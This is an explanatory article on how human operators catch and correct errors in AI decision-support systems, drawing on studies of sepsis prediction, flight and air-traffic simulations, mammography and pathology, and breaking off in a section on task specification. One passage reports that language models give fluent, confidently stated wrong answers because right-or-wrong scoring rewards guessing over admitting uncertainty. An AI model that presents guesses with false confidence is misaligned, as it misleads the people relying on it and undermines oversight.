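# How operators can detect and correct errors in AI decision-support systems

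## What is an AI decision-support system, and what does catching its errors involve?

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person alerts, diagnoses, predictions or recommended plans and leaves the decision to that person. Pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors all work with such systems. The operator is the trained person who uses the output in live work and can accept, change or reject it. Older systems ran on sensors and hand-written rules. Many newer ones use models that learned from data, and some give their advice in ordinary prose. Some systems are very widely used. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 US hospitals were running one commercial model in August 2025, by its maker's count. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

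The usual argument for keeping a person in the decision is that the person will catch the software's mistakes. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) call this a central promise, but say that in practice people often cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. An operator who cannot do this may get worse results than the software would alone.

### Advice and action

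Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that machines can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Decision support may do any of the first three, but not the fourth. Software that tells a pilot to climb away from approaching traffic is decision support, but an autopilot that flies the climb itself is not, even if both use the same calculation.

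The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) makes a version of this distinction. It describes software that informs or influences a clinician's decision but is not meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. Its examples include an alert that two drugs interact, a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and a proposed treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, which the clinician reviews, revises and finalises. Because the guidance is meant to determine which software is not regulated as a medical device, its category is narrower than the ordinary meaning of decision support. For example, software that marks a suspected nodule on a scan is still regulated as a device, but it is decision support in the general sense because the radiologist makes the decision.

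AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, are a borderline case of decision support when they pause to ask for approval. The approval step puts a human in the loop, meaning that the output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. But it demands much more of that person than reviewing a marked scan demands of a radiologist, who can see the whole scan on the screen. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to judge each decision point as an expert would, guard against unintended outcomes, and keep track of the agent's goals, its plan and what it has already done.

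### How the advice can be wrong

The sepsis model illustrates several kinds of error. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Wong and colleagues studied its second version across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems.

The most obvious error is a missed problem. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, which meant it missed the other 40%. A lower threshold would catch more cases but also raise more false alarms, which already made up most of the alerts. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters in the analysis involved sepsis, and the model flagged roughly 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or about 163 patients. So only 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the best of the four sites reached 26%.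 Most of this is because sepsis is rare, so even a modest error rate among the many patients without it produces more false alarms than true ones. The proportion of false alarms is even higher when every score is counted separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of the same model at another site, counted this way and found roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

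A system can also detect a real need to act and then propose the wrong action. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people chose between manoeuvres with the help of an automated aid. They did not follow the aid blindly, but they still accepted its recommendation in 56.6% of trials when the recommended manoeuvre was the worse choice, compared with 75.3% when it was the right one.

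An error is harder to see when the system correctly answers a different question from the one its operator is asking. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the sepsis model learned to predict one definition of the condition, Sepsis-3. In the form that Wong and colleagues applied, that definition counts an infection as suspected only once staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an untreated patient does not count as a case. The doctor at the bedside wants to know whether the patient needs treatment now. A related flaw in the model's first version was that it used antibiotics as an input, so a high score could partly reflect a suspicion the doctors already had.

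A system can also be brittle, meaning that it performs poorly in situations that the designers or the training data did not cover. The sepsis model's developer advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases were in this group. Performance also differed between hospitals, even though each had tuned the model on its own past patients. The chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, a common measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. It was lowest at the two sites that consisted only of a large specialist centre.

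These faults lead operators into two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is following wrong advice. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a system's output over other available information, makes both more likely. The two need different defences because only a commission error begins with advice that someone could check.

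### What is different about learned models

A failed sensor often leaves a trace, such as a frozen reading, a blank field or a value that disagrees with a second instrument. A bad rule usually produces the same error whenever its conditions recur, and an engineer can often read the rule and see why. Errors in learned models tend to leave fewer clues.

An AI system's errors can be plausible. A language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, and *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025) argues that this fluency hides uncertainty from the reader. The paper also cites OpenAI's explanation that tests which mark answers only as right or wrong give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing with confidence.

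A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, about a hard academic test for AI, gives Scale AI's figures of 1 May 2026, in which the four best models had calibration errors of 38% to 51%. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Newer models answer far more of the questions correctly, but a higher score does not by itself make their stated confidence accurate. *SciPredict* (2026), which tested how well models predict the results of scientific experiments, suggests a partial remedy. Human experts' ratings of how difficult and how feasible a prediction was tracked the models' successes better than the models' own ratings did. This is mildly encouraging for operators, who may know which cases deserve suspicion, but rating a question is very different from catching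 a wrong answer during a shift.

The errors are also hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose systems as "jagged", because the leading ones answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A system's success on a hard case is therefore only weak evidence that it will handle easy ones, whereas the same success by a human colleague would be decent evidence.

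Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose models, but much decision support doesn't use them. The second version of the sepsis model, for example, is a collection of decision trees that outputs a number. Operators still can't tell from a score of 40 alone whether it is right.

### From noticing to correcting

In a systematic review of research on people and automation, McBride, Rogers and Fisk call the operator's task "error management" and divide it into detecting, understanding and correcting errors. In practice, correcting an error has two parts, deciding what is right and acting in time for the decision to help.

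Air traffic control shows how demanding it can be to catch and correct an error. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people manage a simulated sector with automation that helped to detect conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Sometimes the automation failed to resolve a conflict. In a real control room, the controller gets no signal when this happens. They have to notice two tracks converging, establish that the automation has missed the conflict and isn't dealing with it, choose a new heading or altitude that doesn't create another conflict, and give the instruction while the aircraft are still far enough apart. In the experiment, which used conventional automation, people resolved the missed conflicts faster when the automation had been doing less of the work.

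Each step can fail by itself. An operator may sense that a recommendation is odd but be unable to say why, or may correctly see that it is wrong but replace it with something worse. The right remedy often depends on what went wrong, though operators may be tempted to skip finding out. A sepsis alert may be absent because the patient doesn't have sepsis, because a blood count is missing, or because the model scores that case badly, and a nurse would respond differently to each.

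Operators' ability to catch errors is limited by the time they have. The FDA does not accept that clinicians can independently review software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because they are unlikely to have enough time. Even in slower settings, the time available varies a lot. When the sepsis model was right, its first alert came a median of 1.9 hours before onset at one health system and 10.3 hours before onset at another. Checking an alert uses up some of that time.

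### The four outcomes

The advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. An operator who accepts them all makes 50 wrong decisions. Two other operators each reject 60% of the wrong recommendations, but one also rejects 2% of the right ones and the other rejects 4%.

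| Advice | Operator's response | Final decision | Rejects 2% of right advice | Rejects 4% of right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Right | 931 | 912 |
| Right | Rejects (under-reliance) | Wrong | 19 | 38 |
| Wrong | Accepts (over-reliance) | Wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Right | 30 | 30 |
| **Wrong decisions in total** | | | **39** | **58** |

The first operator cuts the errors from 50 to 39. The second catches as many of the system's mistakes but ends up with 58 errors, more than with no operator. The two differ only in how often they overrule good advice. Because good advice is so common, a difference of two percentage points in that rate is enough to make the second operator add errors overall instead of reducing them.

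An operator reduces errors only if more than half of their rejections are correct. The first operator was right in 30 of 49 rejections and the second in 30 of 68, so only the first reduced errors. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *h* the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects and *f* the share of right advice that they reject. The operator reduces errors when (1 − *a*) × *h* is greater than *a* × *f*. This is harder to achieve with a more accurate system, because *h* must be more than 19 times *f* at 95% accuracy and more than 99 times *f* at 99%. An operator who rejects 60% of the wrong advice must therefore reject less than about 3.2% of the right advice at 95% accuracy, and less than about 0.6% at 99%.

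People can fall well short of the test. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they made about 64% of decisions correctly, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. The participants were ordinary car buyers, and the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice well below what would be acceptable in a cockpit, so the size of the loss does not carry over to trained operators. The balance was also quite different in the question-answering teams of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from the AI's help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

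An acceptance rate alone shows little about how well an operator catches errors. The first operator in the table accepted 951 recommendations from a system that was right 950 times, yet 39 of the final decisions were wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues give a smaller example in which 7 of 10 recommendations are right and a person accepts 7. The final accuracy can be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 the person accepts.

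The arithmetic is correct only if every rejection of wrong advice leads to a right decision and every rejection of right advice leads to a wrong one. That is true when there are only two options, as with the car prices, but often not in other cases. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may settle on another wrong one, in which case the table overstates the operator's performance. The table understates it when a controller rejects a sound plan but chooses a different one that works equally well.

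The table also gives all wrong decisions equal weight. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues against this for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training and supervisors, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. If accepting wrong advice does more than about 1.3 times the harm of rejecting right advice, the second operator is worth having after all. With warnings, rejecting right advice may be the more harmful error, since a pilot who dismisses a true collision alert risks far more than one who climbs unnecessarily.

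## Why do operators miss the system's errors?

Operators often miss an error even when the evidence that would reveal it, such as a gauge reading or a shadow on a scan, is on their screen. Researchers usually attribute this to automation bias or to complacency, which means checking a system too little because it seems reliable. Complacency affects where operators look and automation bias affects what they decide, and a single missed error can involve both.

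### The first experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied the problem in the 1990s with simulated flight tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Eighty students each did three jobs at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had the aid, which announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid was conventional automation with scripted faults, not a learned model.

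Over eight short flights with 100 events, the aid failed to flag six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, an omission rate of 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, a commission rate of 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

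The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. By subtraction, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. If people kept using it the same way, it would stop helping once it was wrong about one time in five.

The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so simple over-trust does not explain these results well. They also did not shift the attention they saved to the joystick task, where the two groups did not differ significantly.

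In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran simulated flights with glass-cockpit pilots, who fly with computer displays instead of dials, because students working for course credit are a poor stand-in for pilots. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This pattern appeared only in a later analysis, so it may just mean that careful pilots both feel responsible and check more.

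The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. In another simulator study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although they said in interviews that they would only have reduced it to idle. Operators' accounts of how they respond to alerts are therefore weak evidence of what they do.

### Attention moves away from the raw data

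Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) traces complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. An operator has several tasks and cannot watch everything. When an aid has worked well on one task, the operator checks the raw data for that task less often and looks more often at the others. This usually does no harm, because the system is usually right. The operator sees no sign of a problem, so the habit grows stronger, a process known as learned carelessness.

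If the system then fails to raise an alert, the operator is not looking at the data that would reveal the problem and makes an omission error. If it gives wrong advice, the operator may make a commission error by following the advice without looking at the data that contradict it, or after looking at them without taking them in. A failure that the operator notices interrupts the cycle, and trust drops sharply before slowly recovering.

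On this account, skill at the task only partly protects operators, because the habit comes from experience with the system. The studies in the review fit this account. Pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. In a realistic simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used an aid that identified conflicts several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer of them detected the conflict than when they had handled the traffic manually.

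Eye-tracking measures attention more directly. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. In those cases the readers looked less often and for less time. The attentional account predicts this, though readers may also look only briefly because they decided early that an image was normal.

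Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which gives competing demands a large role, is less complete when the operator has only one task. Much of the early research had people do several tasks at once, but researchers have since found automation bias in people doing only one. This suggests that the effort of checking can be enough to discourage operators from doing it.

### The output replaces the search

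An operator who has seen the contradicting evidence may still give it too little weight. Skitka used written scenarios to try to separate this failure from never having looked at the evidence. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft and hearing a bang. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

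The average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, whether or not it was the computer. A similar scenario about a car engine, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the flight tasks had followed wrong instructions mainly because they had not checked the other instruments, rather than because they had checked them and discounted what they saw. They had used the system's output as a shortcut and stopped looking for more information.

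That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat further than the evidence. The scenarios gave students both readings and the exact reliability of each, and nothing else competed for their attention. The results show that people can weigh a computer fairly against a gauge under good conditions, but not that pilots who glance at a contradicting gauge in a busy cockpit will do the same. The average also hides two clusters of students, one leaning moderately towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

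### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency of an early piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. An operator who sees the system's estimate first may adjust away from it, but not far enough. To measure the pull, researchers compare a person's own estimate *I*, the advice *A* and the final judgement *F*. If the person gives the advice a weight *w*, then

*F* = (1 − *w*) × *I* + *w* × *A*

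A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) estimated these weights in pathology, using a working AI model instead of invented advice. Its 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the model's estimate on screen. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In their final judgements, participants gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimates and 0.44 to the model's. Under a ten-second countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

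Giving the model nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because averaging two independent and about equally good estimates cancels out some of the error. The experts' average error fell with the model's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The better evidence for anchoring is that the experts also moved towards poor advice, though less strongly than towards good advice.

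Averaging is riskier when a decision depends on a threshold. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Suppose an expert working alone would correctly estimate 20%, but the model's estimate is 40%. If the expert gives the model's estimate a weight of 0.44, they settle on about 29% and send off an unsuitable sample.

At this threshold, experts using the model went from wrong to right in 29 of 560 assessments and from right to wrong in 38. Although the model improved the average estimate, it slightly increased the number of errors at the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues treat the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, close to the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

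The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the model was right, so it does not measure how often wrong advice misled the experts. Nobody repeated the task without the model, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings of a difficult image. Time pressure did not affect the number of these cases, which was 19 with the countdown and 19 without, but their average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

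### Shared responsibility

Operators may also check less because they feel checking is partly the system's job. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But the students answered the questions about responsibility after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

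Adding a second person does not necessarily solve the problem. Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs on the same flight tasks, using students as participants. Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six opportunities for each, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task. Another is that the experimenters kept the co-pilots busy with 75 multiplication problems. The study therefore provides little evidence about a second person whose only job is to check.

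In the same experiment, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify every one. Explaining omission and commission errors to them reduced commission errors from 3.84 under the standard instructions to 2.59. It did not reduce omission errors, where there is no advice to prompt a check.

### Rare errors

The more accurate a system is, the less often a check finds an error. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and each check takes 30 seconds, an operator who checks them all will spend more than eight hours, on average, for each error found. Almost every check confirms that the system was right, so operators learn to stop checking.

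Whether operators catch a system's errors seems to depend on how consistent the system is, as well as how accurate. Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency falls sharply when an aid's reliability varies over time, presumably because the bad spells remind people to check. Practice with a consistently reliable aid does not reduce complacency in this way.

Rare errors are also hard to study. An experiment needs enough errors to measure how often participants miss them, so its system usually fails far more often than anyone would accept in real use. The aid in Skitka's first experiment was wrong on 12% of events. Frequent failures remind participants that the system is fallible, so the experiments may understate how easily operators miss an error that comes once a year. They may also overstate it, because participants have less reason to be careful than a pilot with passengers on board.

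### What happens to trained professionals

In a mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the advice they saw was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

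| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Approximate accuracy on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%, and only the very experienced group did about that well. All three groups also answered wrongly on nearly a fifth of the images where the suggestion was right. They relied on the suggestions too much for some images and too little for others.

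These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have read correctly alone. When a suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups, which is more direct evidence that the suggestions influenced them. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

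There is less evidence on doctors who use language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had trained in AI literacy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) appears to refer to the same trial, and describes it as randomised and using a state-of-the-art model. The result suggests that general education about AI is not enough protection, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a model would mislead doctors on a ward. Sánchez classes the evidence of harm from reliance as a "signal" because it comes from single studies or designs with important limitations.

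Future army officers did better than the public in a test with simulated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

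On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right; for trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also responded more to information about how well the source had been tested. They switched answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. This information made almost no difference to the public.

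Kahn and colleagues present training as a likely but unproven explanation for the gap between the cadets and the public. The cadets knew more about AI and were also better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both factors, and neither predicted errors by itself. However, the cadets were also volunteers from a selective institution, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

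### How general is the bias?

Some researchers doubt that automation bias is as widespread as the best-known experiments suggest. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did realistic tasks, and these included all four studies that found none.

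Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to make an effort. A crowd worker who wants to finish quickly may accept every recommendation without particularly trusting AI. This probably explains part of the bias in laboratory studies, including those with students. It explains less about the controllers who missed conflicts in a realistic simulation, or about radiologists reading mammograms, although no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers in the experiment. Counting studies is also a crude method, because a study with few wrong recommendations gives participants few chances to err and may miss bias that is present.

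People also reject good advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to an algorithm's, despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have distrusted its answers or not known how to get good answers from it.

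Kahn and colleagues report much more aversion than bias in their experiment, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The public sample made about 3,500 identifications in the easier rounds, and roughly 45% of rounds came with AI advice. That gives about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 they analysed, so the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

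In the used-car experiment, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. This suggests that people don't simply defer to machines, but they can still show automation bias, because the same person can dismiss one correct recommendation and accept a wrong one minutes later. Anchoring may help explain this. In the aircraft experiment, people chose an answer before they saw the advice, and few changed it. The radiologists saw the suggestion while making their assessments, and their accuracy depended heavily on whether it was right. In both cases people may have stayed close to the first answer they had, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

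A more basic objection is that it can be rational to follow a system without checking it. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss that catching it would prevent and *c* the verification cost, the time and effort that the check takes. A check is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If a system makes one error in every 1,000 recommendations, and an operator spends 30 seconds checking each one and catches four out of five errors, each error caught takes more than ten hours of checking. That time is well spent if an error could cause a collision, but not if it would only put a spelling mistake in a log. Skipping the checks in the second case is reasonable, even though the operator will sometimes let an error through.

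Good systems can also improve results even if their users sometimes accept their errors. Sánchez reviews a Swedish screening trial of more than 105,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. These results already include any harm from automation bias, so they show that the benefits outweighed it, but not how many of the AI's misses the radiologists failed to catch.

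Rational deference does not explain the results of Skitka's first experiment. The students knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges were not, and they underestimated the aid's accuracy. They could check it by glancing at another part of the same screen. They still missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, and they did not do significantly better on the joystick task in return. They may have been saving effort, but then the effort of checking must involve much more than the seconds it takes.

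The calculation also depends on knowing *p*, which an operator learns largely from the errors they notice. Someone who rarely checks will notice few errors and conclude that the system is better than it is, so checking even less will seem reasonable. Besides, *p* varies from case to case. A brittle system may be wrong once in 1,000 recommendations overall but once in five for a kind of patient or traffic pattern that was rare in its training data. An operator who relies on the average will check those cases far too little unless they can recognise them.

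## How should the system's task be specified so that errors can be recognised?

Operators can tell whether an output is wrong only if they know what the system's task was. Suppose a system gives a patient a low sepsis score, and two hours later the patient collapses from internal bleeding. The score was correct if the system's task was to predict sepsis, but it was an error if the task was to warn of any sudden deterioration.

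Operators can sometimes avoid a bad decision without a specification. A doctor who can see that a patient is very ill from bleeding will treat them whatever score the system gives. But without a specification, the doctor cannot tell whether a low score was an error or whether the system was never meant to detect bleeding, and so does not know how to interpret a low score for the next patient.

The table shows what a specification has to cover, using an imaginary system that suggests where an airliner should land if it cannot reach its destination.

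| What the specification states | Example for the diversion aid |
|---|---|
| The decision, and who makes it | The captain chooses the airport, and the aid only ranks the options |
| Goals and constraints | Safety comes first, then delay and cost; the runway must be long enough |
| The quantity predicted, and how it differs from what matters | The aid predicts fuel left at touchdown, which is only one part of a safe landing |
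| Inputs the system lacks | The condition of a sick passenger, or what the crew has heard on the radio |
| The operational design domain | Airports in the database, with both engines running |
| When the system must abstain | The latest weather report is more than an hour old |
| Which errors cost most | Ranking an unusable airport first is worse than leaving out a usable one |

### The concept of operations

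In aviation, much of this belongs in a concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use a system and under what conditions. Issue 2 of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, which gives guidance ahead of later rules, sets out what this document should contain. The developer first lists the system's users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected training. For each user, the developer then names the goals and main tasks that involve the system, and divides those tasks between the user and the system.

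The document also contains operational scenarios, which are sequences of actions that respond to a triggering event in a given context and aim to complete a task. A scenario for the diversion aid might begin with a closed runway at the destination and continue through the aid's ranking, the captain's check of fuel and weather, and the call to air traffic control. EASA wants the scenarios to include degraded modes, in which the system is not performing as expected. These are probably the most useful part for catching errors, because a developer writing a scenario in which the aid ranks the wrong airport first has to work out what information would reveal the mistake and how long the captain would have to find it.

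Goals need to be specified with particular care because a recommended plan usually trades one goal against another. EASA notes that a system may be balancing operational needs, cost and risk, and suggests that its explanations to the operator could include this trade-off. Suppose the diversion aid ranks a distant airport above a nearer one. Unless the specification states whether the system should favour airports where the airline has spare aircraft, the captain cannot tell whether the ranking reflects that preference or a fault.

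*Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (2023) describes how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver was supervising it. The designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the vision system was struggling to identify a possible threat, and the car could not detect that the driver was distracted. The paper argues that these two omissions led directly to the death and that the designers had not recognised either function as an important requirement. It uses the term "latent functionality gap" for cases where engineers overestimate a system and a person has to do work that nobody planned for. The car was not a decision-support system, but an advisory system can leave a pilot with unplanned work in the same way. Operators can often point out such gaps if designers ask them early enough.

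### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. EASA uses this term only for the machine learning component, where the conditions include details that affect the model, such as the brightness, contrast and blur of a camera image. It uses "operational domain" for the conditions that apply to the whole system, such as geography and weather.

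An AI component's limits can be tighter than those of the system it belongs to. Suppose an aircraft may land in visibility as low as 800 metres, but the model that finds the runway in camera images needs at least 1,500 metres. Between those two figures, the landing is permitted but the model is working outside the conditions it was designed for. A crew who know only the 800-metre limit have no reason to check the model's output more carefully than usual.

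Limits can also depend on each other. A camera system may work in rain by day and on clear nights, but not in rain at night. A specification that lists weather and time of day separately would wrongly allow rain at night, so EASA provides for ranges that depend on the value of another parameter.

EASA expects developers to use the domain when they choose training and test data, so a system's measured accuracy is weak evidence of how it performs outside the domain. EASA also expects the system to monitor whether conditions are still inside the domain, and operators to receive information about unsafe conditions in time to act on it. Monitoring is straightforward for visibility, which is measured as a number, but much harder for a condition such as "patients similar to those in the training data", which a nurse cannot check at the bedside.

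The approach fits language models less well. EASA's paper does not yet cover models that keep learning in service, or reinforcement learning, which developers use to train most current language models. A model that answers any question also has no obvious limits to its task, but its developer can still name the decisions it is meant to support and test it on those.

### Which stage of the work the system does

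Saying that a system "assists" a controller does not specify what the system does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) allows a more exact description. It distinguishes four stages, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

The stages matter because errors at each one look different to the operator. A system that helps an air traffic controller keep aircraft apart might leave an aircraft off the display. This error is at the first stage, and the controller needs a second source of information to notice it. If the system displays every aircraft but wrongly predicts that two will pass safely, the controller can find the error by projecting their tracks. If it predicts the conflict correctly but proposes a turn towards a third aircraft, the controller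 has to check the proposal against the surrounding traffic. If it also sends the instruction itself, the controller has to notice the error and reverse the instruction while the aircraft is already turning.

An older, influential scheme by Sheridan and Verplank placed automation on a single scale of ten levels. Critics object that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. It also doesn't show which parts of the task are automated. For example, one aid might filter the traffic display heavily but leave every decision to the controller, while another shows all the traffic but recommends a single turn. Asking which is more automated does not help a designer. The first aid needs a quick way to see the unfiltered traffic, and the second needs a way to compare the recommended turn with others.

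EASA builds on the four stages but assigns each system one overall AI level. The same level can cover an aid that offers several options and one that offers a single radio frequency to accept or amend. This makes the level too coarse to show what an operator has to check, though it may help a regulator decide how much evidence to ask for.

The four stages leave open how much to automate. Parasuraman and colleagues propose judging a design mainly by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. They treat the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors as secondary criteria, though both affect how much harm complacency can do.

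### What the system predicts

A system can accurately predict the wrong thing. Many US health systems use software to find patients who would benefit from extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to produce a risk score for the next year. If a patient's score was above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the extra-care programme. It referred other patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who saw information from the patients' records and considered whether to enrol them.

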